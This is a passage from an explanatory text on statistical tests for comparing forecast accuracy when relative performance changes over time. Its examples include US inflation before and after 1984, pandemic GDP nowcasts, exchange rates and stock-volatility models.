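Extra measures and horizons give the forecaster more chances to find a pattern. Trying three measures, four horizons and five split dates produces 60 versions of the table, and even closely related versions will sometimes disagree. Readers can't judge the most striking version without knowing how many others the forecaster tried.

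### Searching for the best split date

A forecaster who fixes the dates before seeing any errors, for example by splitting the record in half, can use an ordinary test of whether a model's advantage changed. If the forecaster instead picks the date with the largest change, the usual threshold of 1.96 is too low. In a long record where relative accuracy never changes, a search over the middle 70% of dates finds at least one statistic beyond 1.96 about 40% of the time. Allowing for the search raises the threshold to 2.97.

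Well-known events can also have more than one plausible start date. A forecaster could date the start of the financial crisis to August 2007, when banks became reluctant to lend to each other, or to September 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed. Reporting results for both dates shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

A similar problem arises when forecasters choose where the evaluation sample begins. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) compares a simple model with a larger one that adds one useless predictor. If a researcher tries every starting point between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and reports the most favourable result, a test at the 5% level wrongly favours the larger model 15% of the time. This false-alarm rate is still above 10% when the researcher searches only between 80% and 90%.

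Spurious results are most likely when the evaluation starts late in the data, which leaves few forecasts to score. An early start gives a longer evaluation sample, which makes real improvements easier to detect. Hansen and Timmermann therefore propose a test based on the smallest p-value across all starting points. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, that p-value has to be about 1% or less. They also point out that a researcher who tries only one starting point may have learned from colleagues which ones work.

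Forecasters also choose how much past data to use when fitting a model (the estimation window). Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that trying several windows creates the same risk of a chance finding, while relying on a single window may miss real predictive ability. Their tests combine results from a wide range of windows.

### Periods defined by extreme outcomes

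Another way to choose dates is by outcome, for instance by scoring only the months with the largest price rises. This favours forecasters who habitually predict extremes, even if their forecasts are poor overall.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that forecasters know in advance, with variance 1/3, and a surprise with variance 2/3. The best forecast is the known part. An "extremist" forecaster always adds 2.5 to it. The RMSEs below are square roots of the published MSEs.

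| Forecast | RMSE, all dates | RMSE, highest 5% of outcomes | MAE, all dates | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 2.07 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.64 | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes, because very high outcomes usually include a large positive surprise. When the outcome is 2, the known part averages only 0.67, so the best forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist adds 2.5 to the known part, so its forecast averages 3.17 and is too high by 1.17. Nobody could have known in advance to add 2.5 on these dates.

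The same bias arises when a forecaster defines "turbulent" months by large moves in either direction. In the same simulated series, doubling the best forecast every time raises RMSE from 0.82 to 1.00 over all dates, but lowers it from 1.64 to 1.23 on the 5% of dates with the largest moves.

Lerch and colleagues find a similar change of ranking in forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2011. They use a score for probability forecasts that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so lower is better. Over all quarters, an autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility scored 0.292 for one quarter ahead, against 0.330 for a version that held both constant. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the constant version was slightly better at one quarter ahead, 0.654 against 0.659, and better by more at four quarters ahead, 0.870 against 0.970.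 About 11 quarters are too few to rule out chance. The inflation results are harder to attribute to chance, because in the quarters with the highest inflation all four models tested seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter.

According to *Forecaster's Dilemma*, the problem is worst when a series is hard to predict. If surprises are small, the best forecast also ranks first on extreme dates. Economic crises are close to the worst case, since much of what makes them extreme is unexpected.

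*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which managers ask whether the forecast was good enough. If they review forecasts only after such days, the forecaster will seem to have underestimated demand even when the forecast probabilities were right.

Grouping dates by the forecast, or by anything else known beforehand, such as the previous month's volatility, avoids this bias. For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted scores that emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. They see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, so anyone using RMSE or MAE has to avoid the bias by choosing the dates differently.

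### The fluctuation test

Instead of choosing a split date, a forecaster can follow the models' relative accuracy through the whole record. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, propose a "fluctuation test" for this:

1. Calculate the loss differential on each of the P out-of-sample dates, as for the Diebold–Mariano (DM) test.
2. Choose a window of m dates and move it through the record one date at a time.
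3. In each window, multiply the average differential by √m and divide by σ̂, the square root of the long-run variance. In the usual version, σ̂ comes from the whole record and is the same for every window.
4. Plot the results and compare the largest one, ignoring its sign, with a critical value that allows for the number of windows.

The critical value depends on the window's share of the record, m/P:

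| Window as a share of the record | 5% critical value | 10% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.393 | 3.170 |
| 0.3 | 3.012 | 2.766 |
| 0.5 | 2.779 | 2.500 |
| 0.9 | 2.248 | 1.950 |

Every 5% critical value is above 1.96, because a test that inspects many windows has more chances to find a large difference. Short windows need the highest values because they overlap less. With 80 monthly forecasts, there are 57 windows of 24 months. For a significant result, the average differential in at least one of them has to exceed 0.61σ̂, compared with 0.40σ̂ for a single 24-month window chosen in advance.

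As with Giacomini and White's test, a significant result doesn't show that the advantage changed, because one model may have been better by the same amount throughout. In that case, the plot may cross the line in some windows and not others by chance.

Giacomini and Rossi's application shows how data preparation can create an apparent change. They compared an economic model of the euro area with purely statistical models by how well each fitted the data in 70-quarter windows. When they removed a trend estimated from the full sample, the economic model seemed to improve sharply in the 1990s. But when they estimated the trend separately in each window, the economic model's advantage at the end of the sample disappeared.

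### Testing for a change at an unknown date

If relative accuracy changed abruptly and only once, a test designed for that pattern can be more powerful. Giacomini and Rossi (2008), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, call theirs a test against a "one-time reversal". It adds two quantities. One is the squared DM statistic for the whole record, which is large when one model is better on average. The other measures the change at a possible split date:

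(d̄₁ − d̄₂)² / [σ̂²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where d̄₁ and d̄₂ are the average differentials before and after the split, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of dates. The forecaster calculates this for every split in the middle 70% of the record and takes the largest sum.

If the sum exceeds 9.83, the forecaster rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level and compares each part with its own critical value, 3.84 for the overall difference and 8.85 for the change. If only the change is significant, relative accuracy shifted, and the estimated date of the shift is the split with the largest value. If only the overall difference is significant, the evidence favours a constant advantage for one forecast. Giacomini and Rossi caution that when both are significant, the test can't attribute the result to a single cause.

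Suppose A's squared error is on average 0.5 lower than B's in the first 40 months and 0.5 higher in the next 40, and the differential otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1. The average differential over all 80 months is zero, so a DM test on the whole record finds no difference in accuracy, but the test statistic for a change at month 40 is about 16. In this example the better model switches from A to B. The statistic would be the same if A's advantage fell from 1.5 to 0.5 and A stayed ahead throughout, so the forecaster still has to check which model was better on each side of the change.

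Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, prefer tests that look only for changes in the average differential. Their "sup-Wald" test splits the sample in two where using a separate average for each part most reduces the sum of squared deviations, compared with using one average throughout. It then divides that reduction by the long-run variance around the two averages. Their "UDmax" test allows for up to five changes.

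Neither test can detect a constant advantage, so Martins and Perron suggest running a break test first and, if it finds no change, testing whether one model was better throughout. If the models are equally accurate throughout, the first step gives a false alarm in 5% of cases and the second in another 0.95 × 5%, for a total of nearly 10%. Martins and Perron count only the second step's false alarms when they argue that this order causes no problem with multiple tests. Using a 2.5% level in each step would bring the total back to about 5%.

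Economists sometimes test whether a model's coefficients changed. Rossi (2021) explains that such a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance, and recommends evaluating the forecasts directly instead. For example, if two models leave out the same variable and its effect grows, both may get worse by the same amount.

### When volatility changes too

Using one σ̂ for the whole record can mislead when volatility differs between periods. In the earlier example with 40 calm and 40 turbulent months, the DM statistics for the separate periods were −1.3 and 1.4. With a common σ̂, the fluctuation statistics for the same periods are −0.1 and 1.9. The evidence for A in the calm period almost vanishes because the turbulent months determine most of σ̂. The evidence for B in the turbulent period looks stronger than it is, although 1.9 is still below the critical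 value of 2.78.

This can also cause false alarms. Suppose two models are equally accurate over a long record, but nearly all the variance of the differential comes from one turbulent stretch covering 30% of the record. The fluctuation statistic for a window over that stretch then has a standard deviation of √(1/0.3), or 1.83, instead of 1. In that window alone, it exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.012 about 10% of the time.

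In an appendix to the 2007 paper, Giacomini and Rossi suggest a bootstrap that allows for changes in variance. The forecaster multiplies each differential by a separate draw from the standard normal distribution and recalculates the test statistic. Differentials from volatile dates still tend to be large in magnitude, but the random signs remove any systematic advantage for either model. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic can get by chance with this pattern of volatility. Because the draws are independent, they also remove correlation between nearby dates, so the method best suits one-step forecasts with uncorrelated differentials.

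### Why a larger change can be harder to detect

A change in relative accuracy can also raise σ̂, which makes the change harder to detect. If the differential averages −5 in one half of the record and 5 in the other, its long-run variance around the overall average is large even if there is little other noise. Adding more lags raises the estimate further, because differentials within each half resemble each other. With 80 forecasts and an estimate that uses 11 lags with declining weights, the change component of the reversal test can't rise much above 8 for a mid-record change, however large, and the critical value is 8.85.

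Martins and Perron found the same problem in simulations based on Giacomini and Rossi's design. When the change came a third of the way through the record and the fluctuation test used windows of 70% of the record, it detected the change at most about 37% of the time. The reversal test peaked at about 55%, while UDmax quickly approached 100%. Giacomini and Rossi had reported much better results, but they assumed that differentials on different dates were uncorrelated and so used the ordinary variance.

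Using few lags preserves the tests' power but risks false alarms when the differentials are correlated. In another simulation by Martins and Perron, consecutive differentials had a correlation of 0.75, and all the tests gave false alarms nearly 70% of the time with the number of lags fixed at two. For one-step forecasts with little correlation, Giacomini and Rossi's tests are more reliable than the worst figures suggest.

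The DM test has a related weakness. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the expected differential varies over time, the rate at which the test wrongly rejects equal average accuracy falls to zero in large samples. The threshold is then too strict, so the test can miss real differences.

These choices have affected results for exchange rates. Giacomini and Rossi compared a random walk with a model that forecasts exchange rates from differences in interest rates, and found periods when the interest-rate model did better. When Martins and Perron allowed for correlated differentials, they found no significant result for the German mark with any of the tests. For the British pound, they used break tests and found a change in September 1990, significant at the 1% level, but only with the adjusted differentials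 that Clark and West recommend for nested models.

The adjusted average favoured the interest-rate model by 0.0002 before that date and the random walk by 0.00004 afterwards. But the t-statistic for the earlier period was only 0.33, so Martins and Perron concluded that the interest-rate model was not significantly better in any part of the record. The change itself is also somewhat doubtful, because these figures imply a standard error of about 0.0006 for the earlier average alone, more than twice the estimated change of 0.00024. The break tests' strong rejection may therefore depend on how they estimate the variance.

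### When three quarters outweigh twenty years

Very brief shocks cause an extreme form of this problem. Suppose the differential on one date is D, so large that the other T − 1 dates have little effect on the average or its standard error. The average is then about D/T. Its standard error is about √(D²/T)/√T, which is also D/T. The DM statistic is therefore about 1, however large D is and however consistently one model was better on the other dates.

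Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this result and show its effect on forecasts of US GDP during the pandemic. They compare the median nowcast (a forecast for the current quarter) from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always forecasts zero growth. GDP in dollars normally grows, so this benchmark is deliberately poor, and any useful test should find the survey better.

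| | 2000–2019 | 2000 to third quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's RMSE | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Benchmark's RMSE | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| Ratio | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| DM statistic | −7.27 | −1.92 |
| Most negative fluctuation statistic | −5.83 | −2.49 |

Adding three quarters of 2020 improved the survey's relative RMSE from 0.22 to 0.16, but the results of the DM and fluctuation tests were no longer significant (critical values 2.03 and 3.01). The RMSEs imply that those three quarters account for about 80% of the survey's total advantage in squared error over 83 quarters. They raised the average advantage, but raised its estimated standard error proportionally more.

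For brief shocks, Iacone and colleagues recommend two other methods. The S test, for shocks with known dates, compares the differentials in the suspect quarters with those in stretches of the same length from the stable period. It indicates a change if the suspect quarters are more unusual than 95% of those stretches. The MAX procedure, for shocks with unknown dates, indicates a change if the largest differential in a monitoring period, ignoring signs, exceeds the largest in an earlier training period. In the GDP data, the largest differential was 96.8 in 2020 and 6.0 in the previous twenty years. If nothing had changed, the chance of the largest differential falling in the last three of 83 quarters would be 3/83, or 3.6%.

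The S test also depends on how the forecaster estimates the correlation between quarters. When the estimate used only the stable years, the statistic was 3,060 against a critical value of 3.6. When it used the whole record, including the shock, the statistic was 0.21 against a critical value of 1.92, which is not significant.

In simulations for a later version of the paper, Iacone and colleagues gave one forecaster a steady advantage of 0.65 over 80 quarters and added a shock in its favour in the last three quarters. The table shows the share of simulations in which each method found a difference.

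| Extra advantage in the last three quarters | DM test | Fluctuation test, 30% windows | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| 13 | 67% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 26 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 52 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The DM test almost always detects the steady advantage when there is no shock, but almost never when the shock is large. The S test and MAX do the opposite, so they show that a few quarters were unusual but not which model was better in the rest of the record. Shorter windows can help the fluctuation test. With windows of 10% of the record, it detected shocks of 26 and 52 lasting three quarters in almost every simulation. However, Iacone and colleagues note that earlier work found windows this short unreliable in small samples.

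### What is lost by leaving out the pandemic

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to leave short periods of extreme instability out of the main evaluation. For the GDP nowcasts, the survey was clearly far more accurate than the benchmark over 2000–2019. Including 2020 would make the overall result look inconclusive, despite twenty years of consistent results.

Leaving a crisis out of the evaluation period can hide the errors that harm users most. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 0.5 in normal quarters and 10 in a crisis, while another has 0.6 and 4. The first model looks better if the crisis is left out. A central bank might still prefer the second, because the first model's larger errors in one crisis could do more harm than years of slightly smaller errors do good.

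Leaving out dates because their outcomes were extreme also favours cautious forecasts, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. The effect can be small. In the simulated series from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, leaving out the 5% of outcomes furthest from zero gives a forecaster who shrinks every forecast by about 17% a lower RMSE than the best forecast, but by less than 1%. Choosing which quarters to drop after seeing the errors is riskier, because the forecaster can remove a favoured model's worst misses and call them exceptional.

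It is safer to choose the excluded dates based on public events, use the same dates for every model, and check whether moving each boundary by one quarter changes the result. The forecaster can then separately report each model's error in each excluded quarter. For the pandemic, these errors come from only one collapse and recovery.

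## Does the best model in one period stay best in the next?

The most accurate model in one period is often not the most accurate in the next, although some rankings last for decades. US inflation forecasting is a well-known example of a reversal, and economists have argued about whether it was real, what caused it, and whether the models were compared against the right benchmark.

### US inflation before and after 1984

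Stock and Watson (2006), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared forecasts of US inflation, measured by the GDP price index, for 1970–2004. Their benchmark was an autoregression, and their Phillips curve models added a measure of economic activity, such as the unemployment rate. A third forecast, which Atkeson and Ohanian proposed in 2001, is the average inflation rate over the past four quarters.

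Each quarter, Stock and Watson refitted the models on all the data since 1960, though they used revised figures instead of those available at the time. They split the record at 1984, when the US economy was becoming much steadier, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. Atkeson and Ohanian had used the same date. These are the results for average inflation over the next four quarters; the RMSEs of the second and third forecasts follow from the relative MSEs:

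| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression: RMSE (percentage points) | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment: MSE relative to the autoregression | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment: RMSE | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Past-year average: MSE relative to the autoregression | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Past-year average: RMSE | 1.95 | 0.58 |

The Phillips curve model's RMSE fell by 58%, but the autoregression's fell by 67%. The Phillips curve model therefore went from an RMSE 6% below the autoregression's to one 22% above it, so the fall in its own RMSE doesn't show that it suited the later period better. Stock and Watson conclude that inflation became easier to forecast, because errors shrank, but that improving on a simple model became harder.

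The pattern also holds for Phillips curves that don't use unemployment. Stock and Watson tested nine versions in both periods, using unemployment, GDP, capacity utilization or building permits. At the four-quarter horizon, all nine had a lower MSE than the autoregression in the first period. In the second period, eight had a higher MSE and the ninth tied.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. According to Stock and Watson, the standard errors of relative MSEs at this horizon range from 0.05 to 0.20, but the ones they publish are for models that use only past inflation, so the Phillips curve ratio may be less certain. If its standard error was 0.20 in each period, the rise of 0.60 is 2.1 times its standard error, which is barely significant. The forecasts also overlap, so by the earlier random-walk formula, the 84 forecasts in the second period are equivalent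 to about 30 independent ones.

### How the inflation process changed

Stock and Watson explain much of this with a model in which inflation π is the sum of a slowly moving trend τ and temporary noise η:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

The shocks ε to the trend are permanent, and their estimated standard deviation fell from 0.91 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004. The standard deviation of the noise fell only from 0.66 to 0.61.

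A trend shock next quarter affects inflation in all four of the coming quarters, one in the following quarter affects three, and so on. Trend shocks therefore add

(4² + 3² + 2² + 1²)/4² = 1.875

times their variance to the MSE of a forecast of average inflation over the year. That is 1.57 in the first period and 0.13 in the second. The rest of the error comes from the noise and from not knowing exactly where the trend is now. In total, the model's MSE falls from 1.99 to 0.35, which is a fall in RMSE from 1.41 to 0.59. Most of the autoregression's improvement would therefore have happened to anyone forecasting inflation from its past.

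The same change helped Atkeson and Ohanian's past-year average. Stock and Watson's model is equivalent to the IMA(1,1) model, whose forecast weights past inflation, from the latest quarter back, by 1 − θ, (1 − θ)θ, (1 − θ)θ² and so on. θ is higher when the trend is steadier relative to the noise. It rose from 0.28 in the first period to 0.66 in the second, so the best weight on the latest quarter fell from about 73% to 34%. The past-year average puts 25% on each of the last four quarters, which was far from the best weights in the first period but much closer in the second.

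Stock and Watson have a less complete explanation for the Phillips curve. Measures of economic activity also became steadier in the Great Moderation, which left less variation to predict inflation from. The relationship with unemployment may have weakened too. In one specification, the coefficient on the unemployment gap (unemployment relative to its long-run trend) went from −0.37 to −0.10, but the standard errors were 0.26 and 0.15, so the change could easily be due to chance.

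Steadier economic activity can explain why the Phillips curve stopped forecasting better than the autoregression, but probably not all of why it then forecast worse. With the right coefficients, a predictor that barely moves improves a forecast only slightly, but it doesn't make it worse. The Phillips curve's MSE was 48% higher than the autoregression's, which suggests that some coefficients no longer fitted or were poorly estimated.

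### Reversals without a change in the relationship

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows in general terms how a model can lose its advantage while its coefficients stay correct. Suppose the outcome is

y = βx + e,

where the forecaster knows x in advance and e is unpredictable. One model forecasts βx and the other forecasts zero, the average of y. Leaving aside estimation, the first model's MSE is lower by β² times the variance of x. If β is 0.2 and the standard deviation of x falls from 2 to 1, this advantage falls from 0.16 to 0.04, although β hasn't changed. The reverse can also happen. If β doubles while the standard deviation of x halves, the relationship has changed but the advantage hasn't.

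Estimation error can make the larger model forecast worse in a period when its advantage is small. With an unpredictable variance of 1, fitting four extra coefficients to 50 observations from the same period adds about 0.08 to MSE. The larger model's MSE is then 0.08 lower than the smaller model's when x is volatile and 0.04 higher when x is steady. A test for a change in β would correctly show no change, even though a different model forecasts better in each period.

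### Was the autoregression the wrong benchmark?

Replying to Stock and Watson, Lanne and Luoto (2010) argue in *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* that the reversal is largely due to the choice of benchmark. They replace the ordinary autoregression with a "noncausal" one, which relates inflation to its later values instead of its earlier ones. This can still produce forecasts because, in such a model, past inflation contains information about future shocks, which the forecaster estimates by simulation.

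The table shows the MSE of the Phillips curve model with unemployment, relative to each benchmark:

| Benchmark and horizon | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregression, four quarters | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Noncausal autoregression, four quarters | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary autoregression, eight quarters | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Noncausal autoregression, eight quarters | 0.93 | 1.66 |

At four quarters the reversal disappears, because the Phillips curve model loses to the noncausal benchmark in both periods. The other eight versions also lose in both, except for one that is slightly ahead in the second. At eight quarters, five of the nine versions beat the benchmark in the first period but lose to it in the second.

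The new benchmark changes the result because it was better than the old one, an ordinary autoregression, in only one of the periods. At the four-quarter horizon, its MSE was 25% lower in 1970–1983 and 1% higher in 1984–2004.

Lanne and Luoto make a good case that the Phillips curve wasn't the best available model in the 1970s. But a third model can't change the reversal between the Phillips curve and the ordinary autoregression, which comes from comparing those two directly. Lanne and Luoto also chose this form of the noncausal model with hindsight, because it generally gave the most accurate forecasts of US inflation, and nobody was using it in 1975.

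The split at 1984 may also hide shorter episodes. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) tested 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of inflation and found that the Phillips curve's performance was "episodic". For example, in the mid-1990s it did worse than forecasts based only on past inflation, but in the late 1990s it did better. Some of this variation is probably chance, because they calculated RMSE over 15 quarters at a time, and 15 overlapping four-quarter forecasts contain only about as much information as five independent ones.

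### Stock returns and exchange rates

Financial forecasters have another reason to expect winning models to stop working. Rossi quotes Timmermann's argument that forecasters quickly adopt a successful model and their trading then removes the pattern it relied on. One study found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. That fits the argument, but it would also happen if the rules had only worked by luck and researchers had published the luckiest ones.

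Much of the evidence concerns the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. Rossi summarizes work by Goyal and Welch, who found that most models with a good past record, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast poorly relative to the historical average return. Another study found that oil prices were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s but not afterwards.

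Rossi's own tests on yearly data show how much such findings depend on the benchmark. Rossi applied the fluctuation test to six predictors, including the gap between the yields on risky and safe corporate bonds. None showed any advantage over the historical average. Five of the six did better than a random walk for a while, and the bond-yield gap did so mostly in the 1950s. A forecaster who used only the random walk as a benchmark would see temporary predictability, even though the historical average might have done just as well.

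Rossi also compares the random walk with the interest-rate model for the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over monthly data since 1973, the errors are 0.0245 for the random walk and 0.0249 for the interest-rate model. Rossi labels these mean squared errors, but they are almost certainly RMSEs, since an MSE of that size would mean that forecasts typically missed by about 16% every month.

The overall gap is only 1.6%, but the fluctuation test indicates that the interest-rate model was more accurate in the mid-1980s but not later. Someone who switched to it because of that early success would have gained nothing. As Martins and Perron's results for the pound showed, though, even the early advantage may not be statistically significant in a test that allows for correlated loss differentials.

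Rossi describes instability as widespread in economic time series, but chose the examples to illustrate it, so they don't show how often a ranking fails to last. Following a fixed set of models and variables from one period to the next is more useful for measuring that.

### Forecasts before and after the pandemic

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) allows model rankings to be compared across two periods for US inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and housing starts. The forecasts come from machine-learning and statistical models and from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the benchmark is an autoregression. The first period is 2007–2019. The second excludes 2020 and, in the appendix tables, ends in early 2025, with 17 quarters for inflation and housing starts and 13 for GDP growth and unemployment.

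The table gives RMSE relative to the autoregression for some of the inflation forecasts:

| Forecast | One quarter, 2007–19 | One quarter, 2021–25 | Four quarters, 2007–19 | Four quarters, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hemisphere neural network | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| LGB+ (decision trees with linear corrections) | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
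| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on synthetic data) | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.96 |

At one quarter, the professional forecasters had the lowest RMSE of all eleven forecasts in the first window and the highest in the second. According to Goulet Coulombe, only the hemisphere neural network, which groups its inputs by economic role, kept its advantage over the autoregression at this horizon. Kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression, had a slightly lower RMSE than the network in the second window, but it had been less accurate than the autoregression in the first. At four quarters it was the only one to keep a clear advantage.

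The appendix gives results for 123 combinations of forecast, variable and horizon (one, two or four quarters). Counting how many beat the autoregression on MSE in each window, with ties as not beating it, gives:

| Variable | Ahead in 2007–19 | Of these, ahead later | Not ahead in 2007–19 | Of these, ahead later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 24 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| GDP growth | 19 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
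| Unemployment | 24 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 2 | 26 | 11 |
| All | 71 | 21 | 52 | 16 |

Of the combinations that beat the autoregression in the first window, 30% also beat it in the second, compared with 31% of those that did not beat it in the first. Overall, success in the first window did not predict success in the second. These totals slightly understate persistence, because few housing forecasts were ahead in the first window and many were ahead in the second. For every variable except inflation, combinations that were ahead in the first window did somewhat better than the rest in the second.

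The combinations aren't independent, because they share the same few quarters and the same benchmark. Goulet Coulombe notes that the autoregression did unusually well in the inflation surge because its training data went back to the high and persistent inflation of the 1970s. Many models can fall behind a strong benchmark at once without changing their order, but for inflation the order changed too. The correlation between the forecasts' ranks in the two windows is about 0.2 one quarter ahead, close to zero two quarters ahead and −0.1 four quarters ahead.

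A model that consistently beat the benchmark in the first window could also do worse than it in the second. Goulet Coulombe measures consistency with the Sortino ratio, borrowed from finance, which divides a model's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its shortfalls. For unemployment two quarters ahead, LGB+ had an exceptionally high ratio of 11.0 in 2007–2019. Its RMSE was 29% below the autoregression's in that window but 69% above it in the second.

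Goulet Coulombe calls the results for the second window suggestive because it is so short. For the professional forecasters' one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts, the correlation between loss differentials in successive quarters was 0.82. If that correlation fades as in a first-order autoregression, the 17 quarters hold about as much information as two independent ones. The forecasters' MSE went from 25% below the autoregression's to 154% above it, but the Diebold–Mariano statistics were only 1.4 and −1.2. The standard errors these imply put the change at about 1.4 times its own standard error. This reversal, the largest in the table, could therefore be chance, and it comes from a single surge in inflation.

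### Volatility forecasts and a ranking that lasted

Forecasts of stock-market volatility give the opposite result. *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2026) compares ten models of the S&P 500's daily volatility, calculated from five-minute returns. The standard model, HAR, predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. In a Markov-switching version, some coefficients depend on which of two hidden states the market is in.

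At a horizon of one day, the Markov-switching model had the lowest loss in 19 of the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, whether Kilic used MSE, MAE or a third measure, QLIKE. Those years include the financial crisis, the pandemic and several quiet stretches, so there is little sign that different models suit calm and turbulent years. At 22 trading days, ARFIMA, a long-memory model, had the lowest loss in 16 or 17 years, depending on the measure.

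However, a model can also keep its lead across periods because of a persistent flaw in the comparison. ARFIMA's MSE is 0.104 at one, five and 22 days, although forecasting a month ahead should be much harder than forecasting a day ahead. HAR's MSE rises from 0.093 to 0.246 over the same horizons. Kilic states that all the forecasts use only information available on the forecast date. But the ARFIMA equation relates volatility on the target date to its values on the days just before, and for a 22-day forecast most of those days come after the forecast date. If the calculations followed the equation literally, ARFIMA's wins at longer horizons came from forecasts that weren't out-of-sample.

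The Markov-switching model's lead at the one-day horizon also deserves checking, because its MSE is 45% below HAR's while the other eight models are all within about 12% of HAR. A gap that large could appear if the estimate of the hidden state used the outcome being forecast.

### Why volatility forecasters use QLIKE

QLIKE keeps volatile periods from dominating an average the way they do with squared error. For an outcome y and a forecast f, it is

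QLIKE = log f + y/f.

A perfect forecast scores log y + 1. Subtracting this leaves the part of the score that is due to the forecast being wrong:

y/f − log(y/f) − 1.

This depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. Suppose a model's forecast is always 20% too low:

| | Volatility of 1% | Volatility of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| QLIKE | 1.03 | 2.41 |
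| QLIKE above a perfect forecast | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The squared error is 16 times as large in the volatile period, but the excess QLIKE is the same. The raw QLIKE still rises, because even a perfect forecast scores higher when volatility is higher. A forecaster comparing periods should therefore use the difference in QLIKE between two models on the same dates, which cancels the log y + 1 term. Comparing one model's raw QLIKE across the two periods would be misleading for the same reason as comparing its RMSE, since both tend to rise with volatility.

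Kilic cites a 2011 paper by Patton for two other properties of QLIKE, one of which is robustness to noise in the outcome. Nobody observes volatility directly, so forecasters use an estimate from returns. For a forecast f and an estimate y, the expected score is log f + E[y]/f, so if the estimate is right on average, its noise doesn't change which forecast has the better expected score. MSE has this property too, but MAE doesn't, because the median forecast minimizes expected MAE, and noise can move the median even if the mean stays the same.

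QLIKE also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The penalty is 0.31 for a forecast of half the true volatility and 0.19 for a forecast of twice the true volatility. This suits a bank that could lose more by underestimating risk than by overestimating it, but someone with the opposite concern would need another measure.

### Can a forecaster switch models in time?

A forecaster can use a reversal only if they notice it early enough. After 1984, the RMSE of the Phillips curve model with unemployment was 22% above the autoregression's. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for a ratio of RMSEs implies that a forecaster would need about 25 independent forecasts before a gap of this size typically became significant in a one-sided 5% test. With overlapping four-quarter forecasts, this would take about 70 quarters, or 17 years. With a correlation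 of 0.9, it would take about nine years.

Forecasters can switch models before a difference in accuracy is statistically significant, but they will then react to chance more often. The model with the best recent record can also be the wrong one to use just before a crisis. Rossi reports Ng and Wright's finding that the predictors that would have helped to forecast the recession of 2007–2009 were different from the ones that worked in normal times.

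One alternative is a single model that adapts. In Stock and Watson's inflation model, the best value of θ rose after 1984. They tested the matching forecasting rule with θ fixed near its best value for each period, and with θ estimated from the latest ten years of data. These are the MSEs relative to the autoregression at four quarters:

| Value of θ | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
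| Fixed at 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Estimated from the latest ten years | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The adaptive version is close to the best in both periods, though it isn't the best in either. It is also the only one of the three that a forecaster could have used at the time, since Stock and Watson chose the fixed values after seeing the data. But it is slow to adjust, and when θ was changing quickly in the late 1980s, it did worse than the past-year average because much of its ten-year window was out of date. The standard errors of these ratios are between 0.12 and 0.23, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

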